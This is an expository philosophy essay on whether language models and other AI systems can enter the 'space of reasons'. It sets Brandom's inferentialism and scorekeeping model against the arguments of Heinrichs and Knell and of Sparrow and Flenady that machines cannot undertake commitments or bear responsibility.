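# Can AI systems stand in the space of reasons? The recent arguments against, and the inferentialist replies

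## What the space of reasons is and what it takes to be in it

In philosophy, the space of reasons is the sphere in which people's beliefs and statements count as justified or unjustified, and in which it makes sense to ask someone why she believes what she does. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars introduced the phrase in 1956. John McDowell and Robert Brandom later built much of their work on it, Brandom through inferentialism, the view that the meaning of a claim lies in what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. Philosophers now disagree about whether AI systems can be in the space of reasons. Some hold that these systems, however fluent, cannot have reasons or answer for what they say, and so are not in it. Others take Brandom's theory to imply that a system able to give and ask for reasons is already in it.

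The systems at issue are mostly language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to converse, reason and use tools. Unlike a thermometer or a shop's recommendation engine, a language model can respond to "Why do you think so?" with a sentence that has the form of a reason. If the user objects, the next output may defend the first claim or withdraw it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, point out that AI already makes important medical, legal and administrative decisions, including some about who goes to prison and who gets a housing loan. Patients and defendants will want the grounds for such decisions, so it matters to them whether the machine's output is itself a ground or only an event from which a human being might extract one.

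### Sellars on knowing, McDowell on nature

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars attacked an old view of knowledge. On this view, a person can know some observations, such as that this thing is green, without inferring them and without knowing anything else, and the rest of her knowledge about the world rests on them. Sellars agreed that nobody infers that the thing is green, but he denied that anyone could know it without knowing other things.

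Sellars's argument starts from a crude alternative, the "thermometer view". On this view, a person's saying "This is green" expresses knowledge if it comes from a tendency to say those words when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars sets this view two hurdles. First, the report needs authority. The crude view can partly explain this, since other people can infer from a reliable speaker's report that a green thing is there. Second, the speaker must recognise that authority herself, which Sellars calls the decisive hurdle. To clear it, she needs several things a thermometer lacks: the concept of green, the concept of saying "This is green", some idea of what standard conditions are, and the knowledge that in those conditions her saying so is a reliable sign of green things.

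The space of reasons gets its name from a remark in section 36. Sellars writes that when we call some state of Jones's a state of knowing, we are placing it in the logical space of reasons, where people justify what they say and are able to justify it, and not giving an empirical description of it. Suppose Jones is looking at a traffic light. A physiologist could record the whole causal process, from the light reaching his eye, through the activity in his visual cortex, to the movement of his lips. Saying that Jones knows the light is green gives him a standing and adds nothing to that record. He may tell others about the light, and they may ask him how he can tell.

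One objection to this account is that it leads to a regress. If knowing that something is green requires knowing that one's reports are reliable, and that knowledge comes from earlier observations, then those observations would need the same backing, and nobody could ever start. Sellars replies that Jones only has to know *now* that his past reports went along with green things. When he made them, he may have been saying "This is green" in the right places out of habit, without yet knowing that anything was green. So a speaker can enter the space of reasons after a long period of forming habits outside it. On Sellars's view, then, anyone who wants to exclude machines because of how developers train them needs a further premise.

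McDowell (2000), in *Reason and Nature*, recasts the contrast as one between two ways of making sense of things. We can place something among the considerations for and against it, as we do when we understand a person's behaviour as rational, or we can bring it under lawlike generalisations, as natural scientists do. In his earlier book *Mind and World*, he called nature, so far as scientists understand it through such generalisations, the realm of law. Water boiling in a pan belongs only to that realm, because it doesn't boil for reasons.

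McDowell holds that something can have reasons and still be part of nature. Human beings come to inhabit the space of reasons by learning a language, he thinks, and in doing so they acquire a second nature, which is still nature even though lawlike generalisations do not capture it as such. He was not writing about machines, but his point answers the quick argument that a language model cannot be in the space of reasons because it runs on arithmetic in silicon. Running on silicon shows that the model has a place in the realm of law, but every human brain has a place there too, so a description of the hardware does not settle whether the model is also in the space of reasons.

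### Copper, and a parrot

On Brandom's account, speakers are able to give reasons because they have mastered inferences of a certain kind. In an example that Sparrow and Flenady take from him, somebody who claims that a coin is pure copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity and to deny that it is aluminium. Philosophers call such steps material inferences, because they are good in virtue of what a word like "copper" means rather than their logical form. If "rubber" replaces "copper", the inference to conducting electricity has the same form but is a bad one. A logician can add the premise that all copper conducts electricity, but Brandom thinks the inference was already good without it. For him, grasping the concept of copper consists in knowing which of these steps to take and which combinations of claims to avoid.

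Keller, discussing Brandom's reading of Hegel, quotes Brandom comparing the link between being copper and conducting electricity to the link between being triangular and being polygonal. In both cases, anything with the first property must also have the second. The inference from copper to conductivity therefore applies to hypothetical cases as well as actual pieces of copper, so if this wooden spoon were copper, it would conduct electricity.

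A coin cannot be both wholly copper and wholly aluminium, but a speaker can claim that it is, though she would be wrong to. Sparrow and Flenady stress this difference in their summary of Brandom, and it is where norms enter his theory of meaning. On that theory, the content of a claim consists in what people who make it ought, and ought not, to go on to say.

Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, uses a parrot to separate this mastery from mere reliability. The parrot squawks "That's red" whenever something red is in front of it, just when a human observer would say so. Both have a reliable differential response, a regular reaction to one kind of stimulus, as does a thermometer whose needle moves when the temperature drops below 70 degrees. Brandom argues that neither the parrot nor the thermometer applies a concept, because neither can tell what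 follows from its response or what would be evidence for it. In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom adds that these responses mean nothing to them, though they can mean something to us.

A twenty-month-old who toddles into the living room and announces that the house is on fire is not, in Brandom's view, claiming that it is, since he does not know what he would be making himself responsible for. His seven-year-old sister does claim it when she says the same words, because she knows that a fire means the family is in danger and should get out, and that a kitchen full of smoke would be evidence of one. When Sparrow and Flenady retell the story, they emphasise what the child is about to do. On their account, a two-year-old who is not going to grab his favourite toy and run does not really mean it. This difference in emphasis is small for children but much larger for a language model, which can list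 the consequences of a house fire at length but never has to escape one.

Brandom requires speakers to be able to justify less than Sellars did. He finds it excessive to require that an observer know her own reports to be reliable. If she is good at spotting lighted candles in dark rooms, she can be entitled to "There is a candle" without being able to cite her record, as long as whoever credits her with the knowledge can cite it. But Brandom applies this only to speakers who already understand what they are claiming. Something that can never tell a reason from a non-reason has no beliefs, and so has nothing that could count as knowledge. On this view, accuracy alone does not give a diagnostic program beliefs or knowledge, since a good thermometer is accurate too.

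### Keeping score

Brandom (2018) holds that to make a claim is to use one's authority to make oneself responsible. The speaker takes on a *commitment*: she is bound by the consequences of what she has said and has to defend it if someone challenges her. Being justified in that commitment is a separate status, *entitlement*, and the question of whether she has it can always arise. Entitlement can pass from one commitment to another, which is why a claim can serve as a reason as well as need one.

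Commitments and entitlements are normative statuses, ways of being bound or justified. Brandom thinks there were none until people adopted normative attitudes, that is, treated each other as bound or entitled. Sparrow and Flenady repeat his example of a chess player. I may think I am good at chess, but whether I have the status of a good player depends on recognition from people whose judgement of chess I respect.

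On this model, conversation is a game of giving and asking for reasons in which each player keeps score by tracking what everyone, herself included, is committed and entitled to. Millson's *Queries and Assertions in Minimally Discursive Practices* gives a default-and-challenge rule for entitlement. A speaker is entitled to a claim by default, but an appropriate challenge suspends that entitlement. She can restore it by making another claim that supports the first, or by pointing to someone else who made the claim. As long as no challenge is outstanding, other players may repeat the claim on her authority. The table below applies this to a short exchange, showing the score that a listener would keep if she found every move in order.

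| Turn | Commitments after it | Entitlements after it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to Bob: "It will rain this afternoon." | Alice: that it will rain, and what follows from that (the grass will be wet). Bob: nothing yet. | Alice: to her claim, by default. Bob: to repeat it on her authority. |
| Bob: "How do you know?" | Alice: still that it will rain; she now also owes a reason. Bob: nothing about the weather. | Alice: on hold. Bob: for the moment he may not repeat the claim on her authority. |
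| Alice: "I checked the forecast at breakfast. Heavy rain from two." | Alice: that it will rain, and that the forecast was for rain. Bob: nothing about the weather. | Alice: to the forecast claim by default, and through it to the rain claim again. Bob: to repeat either. |
| Bob to Carol: "It will rain this afternoon, so we should eat indoors." | Alice: as before. Bob: that it will rain, and that they should eat indoors. Carol: nothing yet. | Alice: as before. Bob: to the rain claim through Alice; to the plan through that claim and his own view that nobody wants a wet lunch. Carol: to repeat what Bob said. |
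| Carol: "How do you know?" Bob: "Alice told me." | Alice: as before. Bob: as before, and also that Alice told him. Carol: nothing about the weather. | Bob: to the rain claim, by sending Carol on to Alice, who has to field any further question. |

Bob challenges Alice by asking a question, and Millson argues that a challenge has to be something like a question. Brandom had thought that players could manage with assertions alone. Bob would challenge Alice by saying that it will stay dry. But the two incompatible claims would each have default entitlement, so each would suspend the other, and neither player would be obliged to give a reason, though either could volunteer one. "How do you know?" makes no rival claim about the weather, so only Alice has to give a reason. If Millson is right, a player needs to be able to ask for reasons as well as give them.

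Brandom explains knowledge in the same terms. To treat someone as knowing something is to attribute a commitment to her, attribute an entitlement to it, and undertake the same commitment oneself. These correspond to the belief, justification and truth in the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. By the time Bob talks to Carol he has done all three, so he is treating Alice as someone who knows that it will rain. He could have done the first two without the third. In Brandom's example, you seem to see a candle ten feet away in a dark room, but I know that a mirror stands halfway along and that there is no candle behind it. I can think you are committed to the claim that a candle is there, and entitled to it, without crediting you with knowledge, because I do not accept the claim myself. Knowledge is therefore a social standing, which requires one person who has a commitment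 and another, with commitments of her own, who assesses it.

If a language model takes Alice's place, Bob can say the same thing to Carol, ending with "the chatbot told me", and he takes on the same commitment as before. The philosophers disagree about whether the entries under Alice's name would still be true of the model.

### Four things the phrase can mean

"Being in the space of reasons" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about it don't always notice this. In the least demanding sense, something is in the space of reasons if we can describe it in terms of reasons. We say that a chess program moved its knight because the knight was under attack, or that a dog is at the door because he thinks the family is home. Such descriptions help us predict what will happen, but we may be supplying all the reasons ourselves. Brandom thinks talk of what animals believe and know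 is loose talk of this kind. He says their states share with real knowledge what a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things shares with a person who reports that something is red.

*Responding to reasons* takes more. The system's behavior has to change as the considerations change, and in the direction they support. If a user says that a pan is copper, a language model may answer that it will conduct electricity. If the user then says the pan is really clay, the model may correct its answer. The parrot cannot do this, because its squawk depends on red things and not on evidence about them. Experimenters can test whether a system responds in this way.

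*Being able to play the game* is a general skill of making claims, drawing out their consequences, noticing when two of them clash, asking for and giving reasons, and remembering who has said what. The seven-year-old has begun to acquire it. Sellars seems to have this skill in mind when he writes about being able to justify what one says, and so does McDowell when he suggests that one enters the space of reasons by learning a language. Brandom calls creatures with this kind of understanding sapient, as opposed to merely sentient (capable of feeling).

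*Being answerable for one's moves* is a status, not a skill. After Bob's question, Alice owes him an answer, and he may rightly hold it against her if she has none. People often have the skill of defending a claim without the status of being answerable for it, or the reverse. An actor can brilliantly defend a theory on stage without being committed to any of it. A witness who swears that she saw the car is answerable for that claim even if she can't defend it under questioning.

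Brandom would resist drawing too sharp a line between the skill of giving reasons and the status of being bound by what one says. On his account, making a move in the game of giving and asking for reasons is undertaking a commitment, so someone who cannot be bound by anything she says is not playing the game at all. The distinction rarely causes trouble with people, because we assume the status once we see the skill. It causes much more trouble with language models, because an observer can check whether a model produces the right sentences in the right order, but it takes a separate argument to show whether the model has bound itself to anything by producing them.

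For this reason, the two sides in much of the dispute are arguing about different things. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines cannot assert claims at all, because asserting something means doing something for which others can hold one responsible, and nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. Showing that a model draws every inference about copper correctly does not answer that argument. Equally, a philosopher who places a model in the space of reasons may mean only that it responds to reasons or handles them competently, and the fact that nobody could punish it for a mistake is no objection to that claim. The more ambitious defenders claim, and the critics deny, that AI systems can have rational standing, which is the position of someone who can have reasons and give them, and whom others may properly ask for them, and which requires both competence with reasons and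 answerability.

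## Can an AI system undertake a commitment?

In 2021, when few people had yet talked to a language model, the philosophers Heinrichs and Knell used Brandom's account of knowledge to argue that AI systems are tools and not participants in the space of reasons. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who makes a knowledge claim undertakes a commitment, and with it a duty to give reasons if someone asks for them.
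2. Undertaking a commitment requires normative attitudes. The speaker has to take herself to be bound by what she says, in relation to other people who may hold her to it.
3. Present AI systems seem unable to adopt such attitudes.
4. So they do not make knowledge claims, and we should regard them as very sophisticated tools.

Heinrichs and Knell admit that some examples seem to count against their view. When an online bookshop's recommendation engine suggests a novel, it seems to be claiming that the customer will like it, and it is often right. If a friend asks the customer how she knows she will like the book, she can answer, as Bob did when he sent Carol on to Alice, by pointing to her source. She can say that Amazon recommended it, and few people would find that odd.

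Their second case is a Go program that learned only by playing against itself. It soon became much stronger than the earlier version that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and it found strategies new to human players. Each of its moves looks like an implicit claim that this is the best move. The third case is a neural network that researchers trained on 129,450 clinical images to classify skin lesions. It did as well as the 21 board-certified dermatologists they compared it with. On a phone, such a program might report that a patient has no lesion of concern, much as a dermatologist would.

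People also rely on a thermometer's readings, but nobody thinks it makes claims. Heinrichs and Knell say newer AI systems seem different because they are more complex. They find patterns where people see none, so they seem to have a view of the world that is partly unlike ours. Yet they don't behave as someone with a view should. A bookseller who recommends a novel will say more about it if you ask, and you can later complain to her about the ending. You can't have that conversation with a recommendation engine. Heinrichs and Knell think this explains part of people's unease about AI. They call this unease alienation, as if aliens had entered the space of reasons and were ignoring its rules.

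They answer that no AI system has entered the space of reasons. They compare an AI system to a dog that barks when a stranger comes near the house. The owner may infer from the bark that a stranger is near and lock the door, but she would not seriously hold the dog to account for a false alarm.

They say that present systems "most likely" cannot undertake commitments but that future ones might, and that their view is not dogma. They also allow that the space of reasons may have grey areas at its edges, or inhabitants of different kinds.

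### What the doctor can say

Heinrichs and Knell apply the argument to a medical example. A doctor enters a patient's data into an AI system, and the output indicates a disease of which the patient has shown no clinical sign. They think the doctor should tell the patient and suggest a treatment if there is one. But she cannot treat the output as she would a colleague's diagnosis, because the system has made no claim and so has no authority she can rely on. On their view, the output is only evidence, like a temperature reading or the sounds in a stethoscope, and the diagnosis is the doctor's own claim.

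The patient may then ask the doctor why she thinks he has the disease. She can check the evidence from a thermometer or a stethoscope herself, but she can't check the machine's output. Queloz (2025) attributes this difficulty to deep neural networks computing functions so complex that people cannot readily understand how inputs lead to outputs. Heinrichs and Knell conclude that users cannot take responsibility for what a totally opaque tool produces, and that perhaps they should not count its output as evidence at all. Neither the doctor nor the machine can answer for the diagnosis, because the doctor has no reasons to give and the machine has not claimed anything.

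This is why they turn to explainable AI, the research field that tries to show users why a system produced a particular output. They want the doctor, who has to give the patient reasons, to know what the output was based on so that she can decide how much weight to give it and answer the patient herself.

Yet Heinrichs and Knell underrate the system's past record, which already gives the doctor a reason for her claim. They mention it only in passing, but a record can justify a claim, as it does for Brandom's observer of candles. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades, with good reason, before anyone knew how it worked. If trials have shown that the system is right about nine in ten patients with data like these, the doctor can properly cite that result when asked, "Why do you think so?"

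The doctor can't tell from the system's record whether this patient is one of the exceptions. Suppose he has a rare condition that was missing from the training data. To suspect that the system has gone wrong, she needs some idea of which features its output depended on. If the system is opaque, she can still offer its record as a reason, contrary to what Heinrichs and Knell fear, but she can't say when that reason fails.

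### Systems that answer "why?"

Users could not argue with the systems that Heinrichs and Knell had in mind. Today a patient can describe his symptoms to a chatbot, ask what its suggested diagnosis is based on, and dispute the answer. A reader can also tell a chatbot that the ending of a novel was a cheat, so the contrast with the bookseller is now much weaker.

In a footnote, Heinrichs and Knell distinguish two ways in which the systems they discuss fall short. The systems do not commit themselves to what they seem to claim, a commitment that would rule out claiming the opposite, and they do not commit themselves to giving reasons for it. Heinrichs and Knell consider the second failure more obvious and more problematic. Giving reasons is also where language models differ most from a recommendation engine.

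The first two premises survive this change, because they concern what it is to make a claim, and no new product can refute them. The third premise was easy to support in 2021, because the systems of the time did not defend or withdraw what they seemed to claim. Voice assistants such as Siri answered questions, and Amazon had a "Why recommended?" function, as Heinrichs and Knell note, but a user could not argue with either. A language model does respond to objections, and if the user shows that it was wrong, it may produce the words "You're right, I shouldn't have said that." A critic now has to explain why such a reply does not express a normative attitude.

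In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad approaches the question by examining how a model withdraws its claims. Muhammad challenged an explanation from a Claude Sonnet model by forcing a shift to morally loaded vocabulary and by stipulating an empirical finding that conflicted with one of the explanation's premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but in Muhammad's judgement it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". Muhammad concludes that current models' explanations are tools within our space of reasons, and that the models are not yet unambiguous participants in it.

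One model's handling of one explanation is weak evidence about models in general, and many people withdraw a premise but keep the conclusion. Still, Muhammad has chosen a good thing to examine. On Brandom's account, a speaker who gives up a premise may lose her entitlement to everything she based on it. She ought to work out what else to give up, which is harder than saying "I was wrong."

The other failure in the footnote, not being bound by what one has claimed, may now be harder for a defender of machines to answer. A language model can tell one user that a treatment is safe while telling another that it is not. If a doctor did this, her patients could accuse her of contradicting herself. Whether the model has contradicted itself depends on who the speaker is. If the speaker is the trained network, it has contradicted itself. If each conversation has its own speaker, there is no contradiction,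 but that speaker is gone when the conversation ends, so nobody can later hold it to what it said.

### Marchettoni on complexity and explanation

In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's semantics to criticise recent accounts that exclude AI systems from that space. He argues that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks does not prevent systems built on them from being rational agents. On his view, being able to play Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons is enough to place a system in the space of reasons. He adds that this view reopens the debate about whether algorithms should be transparent or explainable.

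A comparison with people supports him on complexity. No neuroscientist could tell from Alice's neurons why she expects rain. Bob finds out by asking her, and his ignorance of how her brain works doesn't disqualify her as a speaker, because the same standard would disqualify everyone.

But this does not refute Heinrichs and Knell, who exclude AI systems from the space of reasons because the systems cannot undertake commitments, not because they are complex. On their account, a simple program that anyone could follow line by line would be excluded for the same reason. They use complexity to explain why AI systems look as if they are making claims and why the doctor can't answer for the output.

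Complexity matters more to the question of what an explanation is for. If the system is a tool, its users need engineers to tell them what its output depends on, but if it is a player, they can ask it for its reasons, and demanding to inspect the network begins to look like demanding Alice's brain scan. Suppose a skin-lesion program tells a doctor that a mole has an irregular border. She can look at the mole to check. If the border is irregular, she has a good reason to give the patient, whether or not the border influenced the program's output.

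The doctor still does not know whether the program's accuracy depends on the border. If its output depended on something else in the photograph, such as the ruler that dermatologists often place beside a suspicious mole, the reason it gave will not help her spot the cases where it fails. Experiments on models' stated reasons bear on how often this happens. So she still needs the engineers' kind of explanation when the system can talk, even if Marchettoni is right that it can be a player.

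Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, suggest that explainable AI resembles a practice Brandom describes in *Making It Explicit*, in which speakers state the rules they have been following implicitly so that others can object and propose alternatives. Explainable AI would similarly make explicit the inferences behind automated decisions that affect our common life. A tenant whom an algorithm had turned down for a flat could then dispute the rule it applied, whether or not the algorithm could itself take part in giving and asking for reasons.

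### Brandom on the Turing test and how to build a speaker

In the test Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Brandom treats this as a fair test in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). For him, sapience is the ability to do what speakers do with words, so a machine that can really do all of it is sapient.

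Heinrichs and Knell disagree. They suspect that Brandom tolerates the Turing test because of a residual behaviourism, since he thinks normative attitudes can be implicit in the way people sanction each other. They also point out that much of conversation has nothing to do with reasons. "How are you?" is not a knowledge claim, and nobody expects a guest who says "Your lecture was fantastic!" to defend it. This second point is weak, because the judge can ask for reasons. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the questioner asks the witness whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet.

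Brandom's book considers a proposal, which he calls pragmatic AI, for explaining how anything could pass the test. On this proposal, an algorithm could combine a set of basic abilities into the ability to speak, and something that cannot speak could have each of those basic abilities. Long division is a simple model. Someone who can multiply, subtract, and follow instructions about when to do which can do long division, although neither multiplying nor subtracting is itself the ability to divide. If speaking is like this, a programmer could in principle write down what a speaker does.

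Perini-Santos and Barth argue that the proposal fails because of the frame problem, the problem of how an agent picks out what is relevant in a situation and ignores the rest. They imagine two colleagues, Alan and Beto, in a bar after work. A programmer who wants to capture Alan's sense of when to suggest a beer might begin with the rule that colleagues may invite each other to drink, and add that nobody should drink before going back to work. But Beto once had a drinking problem and has not touched alcohol for two months, so the programmer adds a rule against inviting him. Beto then says he is happy to order water while Alan has a beer, so the rules need another exception.

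The list of possible exceptions is endless, and writing separate rules for each type of situation does not help, because the program would first have to recognise the type. In another of their examples, some friends go out for a birthday dinner and find that the restaurant has run out of shrimp stew. They should go somewhere else if their present was to be the guest's favourite dish, but they can stay if it was to pay his bill. Perini-Santos and Barth conclude that no algorithm selects the right way of framing a situation. They think this is a particular problem for Brandom, because people most need to state their implicit rules when the situation shifts, which is where the algorithmic account fails.

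Brandom seems to accept that there is a limit here. He suggests that people acquire some abilities through training, in ways that no algorithm captures. Perini-Santos and Barth note that this closely resembles machine learning, in which a network learns patterns from examples without anyone writing the rules. But they deny that neural networks solve the frame problem. A network that has learned to detect elephants may rely more on skin texture than on shape, and then miss an elephant when the light shows only its silhouette. It does not adjust, as a person would, when texture stops being useful.

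The elephant example comes from research on image classifiers published in 2019, and it is poor evidence about current systems. A current language model will usually follow every twist in the story of Alan and Beto, though no one has given it a rule about ordering water. It may still fail in situations far from its training data, which is the general difficulty that Perini-Santos and Barth have in mind. But their objection is to a theory of how speaking breaks down into simpler abilities. If engineers trained a machine to speak and could not say how it worked, that would be a problem for the theory, but it would not show that the machine could not speak.

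In July 2018, Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, that he saw no reason in principle why computers could not be discursive creatures, that is, users of concepts. He did not think such creatures had to be biological. He said that a computer might join our practice and use expressions that we have already made meaningful, or a group of computers might give meaning to the messages they send each other without our help. He found the second much more challenging, but did not think either impossible.

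What Brandom saw as the biggest technical barrier is closely related to the frame problem. Everyday inferences are non-monotonic, which means that new information can turn a good inference into a bad one. If I put the potatoes in the oven now, they will be ready by seven. If the power is off, they won't be, but if we also have a generator, they will. A competent speaker draws the first inference without checking everything that might defeat it, and reconsiders only when somebody mentions the power. Brandom thought it very difficult to build a machine that could ignore possible objections until they actually arose, and said it remained to be seen whether neural networks were suited to the task. Language models have since become much better at it, which weakens one of his main reasons for doubt.

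### In the game without playing it

In the same interview, Brandom called computers "second-class members" of our discursive community, because we already use them as reporters that extend our senses. Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, also takes a position between treating language models as participants and dismissing their outputs as noise. Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"* that Wolfendale agrees with the sceptics that current models have no beliefs, no intentions and no stable view of the world, but denies that their outputs are therefore meaningless.

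Part of Wolfendale's case concerns how words connect to the world. Most people who talk about black holes or bowel cancer have never observed either, but they can still talk about them meaningfully because they rely on communities of experts. He finds it plausible that language models pick up some of the same content from the human language they are trained on.

He answers the objection about intentions by comparing a model's outputs to rumours. A rumour may have no author who meant it in its present form, because many people have changed it while repeating it. Yet people understand it, question it and try to trace its source. He thinks we differ from current models in that others can ask us for our reasons and reshape our views, so he says the models are in the game but not strictly playing it.

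The comparison works well for meaning but less well for giving reasons. A user can ask a chatbot why a claim is true, and its reply may change under questioning, whereas nobody can question a rumour. Wolfendale's contrast therefore has to depend on whether the chatbot's replies express a view that questioning can change. Within a conversation, they can seem to. But the conversation usually leaves the trained network unchanged, so the next user who asks the same question may get the answer that the first user refuted.

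The distinction between meaning and standing is useful even for someone who rejects the comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) propose Brandom's semantics as a framework for understanding language models, in place of the usual one, which explains a word's meaning by the words that occur around it. They could be right even if no model has ever been committed to anything. A sentence in an old textbook has its meaning because of how people use its words, and someone can use it as a premise long after its author has died.

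It is less clear that Brandom can allow an intermediate status between having commitments and lacking them. He told Frápolli and Wischin that there is a sharp, bright line between sapience and its absence. Chimpanzees may follow norms and recognise each other's status, but they fall on the non-sapient side because nothing suggests that they keep separate track of what someone is committed to and what she is entitled to. If he is right, a second-class member is useful to the players but is not a player, even a weak one. Heinrichs and Knell allow for grey areas, so they are more generous to machines than Brandom is on this point.

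### Is playing well enough?

Marchettoni's condition is that a system can play the game, and "play" can be read in two ways. It may mean making the right moves at the right times, as a chess program does. Many language models would then meet the condition at least in part, but Heinrichs and Knell would deny that it is sufficient, since they think a system could make every move correctly without binding itself to anything. Alternatively, playing may include undertaking commitments, as it does for Brandom. Heinrichs and Knell would then accept the condition, since they say that machines with genuine normative attitudes would belong to the "we" for whom reasons are binding. But they would deny that any present system meets it, and the condition alone gives them no reason to change their minds.

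An earlier paper by Marchettoni, *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* (2014), could be used to defend the first reading. Marchettoni argues that Brandom's appeal to normative attitudes fails to distinguish norms from mere regularities of behaviour. He suggests that everything Brandom says about such attitudes could be restated in terms of dispositions, without any normative words. Treating a claim as binding would then consist in being disposed to draw its consequences, to defend it when challenged and to object when others violate it. A machine could have all of those dispositions, and a critic could not then complain that it lacked the attitude.

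This defence has a serious drawback, because it brings machines into the space of reasons by making that space less than Sellars and Brandom thought it was. Marchettoni meant the point it relies on as a criticism. If a norm is nothing more than what people are disposed to do, it is hard to see how a whole community could be wrong about what its members are committed to. Marchettoni's 2025 argument starts from Brandom's semantics, and it would be unfair to assume that he wants to accept this consequence.

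Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from observations of what ChatGPT does, add assumptions about how mental capacities are connected, and conclude that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. The opposite view also has support among inferentialists. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that sophisticated behaviour cannot by itself establish that a system participates in the space of reasons, because understanding depends on normative statuses that current models do not have. One can therefore accept Brandom's theory of meaning without siding with Marchettoni.

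Heinrichs and Knell have the reverse difficulty. They take their account of claims from Brandom but reject the behavioural test he is prepared to use, and they admit that they have no settled replacement. They note that some philosophers would require self-consciousness and others reflective thought or conscious experience, but that it is unclear how anyone would detect these either. They think an important criterion would be whether we can attribute genuine normative attitudes to a system, but they find it hard to say what behaviour would warrant this. The problem hardly mattered for recommendation engines, whose behaviour did not suggest such attitudes. Much of a language model's behaviour does suggest them, so "they seem unable to" is no longer an adequate answer.

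They also quote Sellars's view that it is a mistake to try to analyse facts about knowledge completely into facts of other kinds, including facts about behaviour. If he is right, no description of what a model does amounts to a description of it as committed, but the same is true of Alice. Bob cannot deduce from the sounds she makes that she is committed to its raining. He takes her to be committed, and her behaviour is his evidence. Sellars's point counts against the idea that standing *consists* in performance, but performance can still be good evidence of standing.

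A defender of machines needs only the weaker claim that playing the game well is evidence of commitment. But this evidence is weaker for a language model than for a person. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text in which people make, defend and retract claims, so a model would probably produce convincing defences and retractions whether or not it had bound itself to anything, much as an actor can defend a theory on stage. Behaviour is stronger evidence when imitation is unlikely to produce it. If a model kept accurate score through a long, unfamiliar argument and dropped the conclusions that depended on a refuted premise without being prompted, imitation would be a less plausible explanation.

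## The argument from responsibility

Sparrow and Flenady think that asserting is an act for which one is responsible, and that machines cannot be responsible for their acts. They would therefore deny that a language model had claimed anything, even if it kept accurate score through a long argument and dropped every conclusion that depended on a refuted premise. For the same reason, they hold that machines cannot testify, in the broad sense in which a friend testifies when she tells you the shop is shut.

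The premise about assertion comes from Brandom, who holds that actions are commitments, as claims are. If I set off to meet you at the station, I commit myself to how things will be, and you may ask me to justify that commitment just as you might challenge something I said. Sparrow and Flenady infer that people can assess assertions morally, as they assess other acts. A speaker who gets something wrong may feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail, her colleagues may stop asking her opinion on the subject, and a professional body may punish her if the mistake was serious enough.

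They rely on wide agreement among writers on AI ethics for the premise about machines. Among those they quote, Deborah Johnson denies that computers have intentions that arise from freedom, and Carissa Véliz regards algorithms as only tools. Joanna Bryson thinks that when a robot does damage, the operator or manufacturer is at fault, as with any other tool. The writers they quote disagree about why machines cannot be moral agents, but all conclude that people are responsible.

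This agreement creates a difficulty that philosophers call the responsibility gap. If an autonomous weapon wrongly kills civilians, its commander may have been unable to predict the attack, and its programmers may have had no control over it. It seems unfair to blame them, yet it makes no sense to blame the weapon. Sparrow discussed this problem in a 2007 paper on military robots.

Sparrow and Flenady argue that there is also a testimony gap. If a machine's output is not a claim, either a person must testify on the machine's behalf or the output is worthless as evidence. But it seems unfair to make someone answer for an output she cannot check. They think people miss this in the debate about autonomous weapons because killing is so dramatic. Suppose an AI system only gives soldiers a list of targets, which they attack as a matter of routine. The soldiers do the killing, but the moral problem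 is no smaller, because they have still handed over the decision about whom to kill.

### Remorse, punishment and a face

Sparrow and Flenady have their own reason for thinking that machines cannot be responsible. In their view, we can hold someone morally responsible only if we can conceive of her feeling remorse and of punishing her, and can imagine feeling remorse ourselves for having blamed her unjustly. These are claims about concepts and don't require anyone to actually feel remorse. An unrepentant murderer is still responsible for what he did, because we know what it would be for him to feel remorse.

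They then follow Wittgenstein in tying these concepts to the body. When a man who has injured someone says he is sorry, we may wonder whether he feels remorse or is only annoyed about losing his licence. We judge partly by his face and tone of voice. If nobody could make such judgements even in principle, they argue, the distinction would have no content. They ask what it would mean to say that something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse, and how anyone would know whether punishing a machine had worked. They think no amount of behaviour by the machine could settle the matter.

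It is not clear that faces matter this much. A man who cannot move his face or speak after a stroke can still feel remorse, and his family may learn of it from what he types. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that he belongs to a species whose members normally show remorse in their faces. But an engineer could give a machine a mobile face and a voice that shakes. Sparrow and Flenady would presumably call its expressions a semblance, and they would then need a reason other than the lack of a face to doubt its remorse.

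They admit that this part of their case is controversial, but say their larger argument does not depend on it. If Brandom is right about assertion, anyone who agrees, for whatever reason, that machines cannot be full moral agents has to accept that machines cannot make claims.

### Vouching for a machine

People rely on machines all day without noticing, which is odd if machines never tell us anything. Sparrow and Flenady explain that in almost every case another person has already vouched for the machine by taking responsibility for the reliability of its output. A shopper who weighs apples is really relying on the people who made and inspected the scale, though she thinks she is relying on the scale itself. The scale does no more than Brandom's parrot, whose squawk lets us infer that something red is nearby. When a person reports that something is red, we can use what she says as a premise,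 and not only the fact that she said it.

When a radiologist vouches for a program that finds tumours, its output becomes her commitment. Other people can then rely on it, and she may have to answer for it. Someone who repeats another person's claim can refer a challenger to that person, but the radiologist cannot refer anyone to the program. Sparrow and Flenady use McDowell's distinction between excuse and justification to say that someone who replies only "the machine said so" is trying to excuse herself and has not justified anything. To justify the diagnosis, the radiologist has to give reasons for trusting the program.

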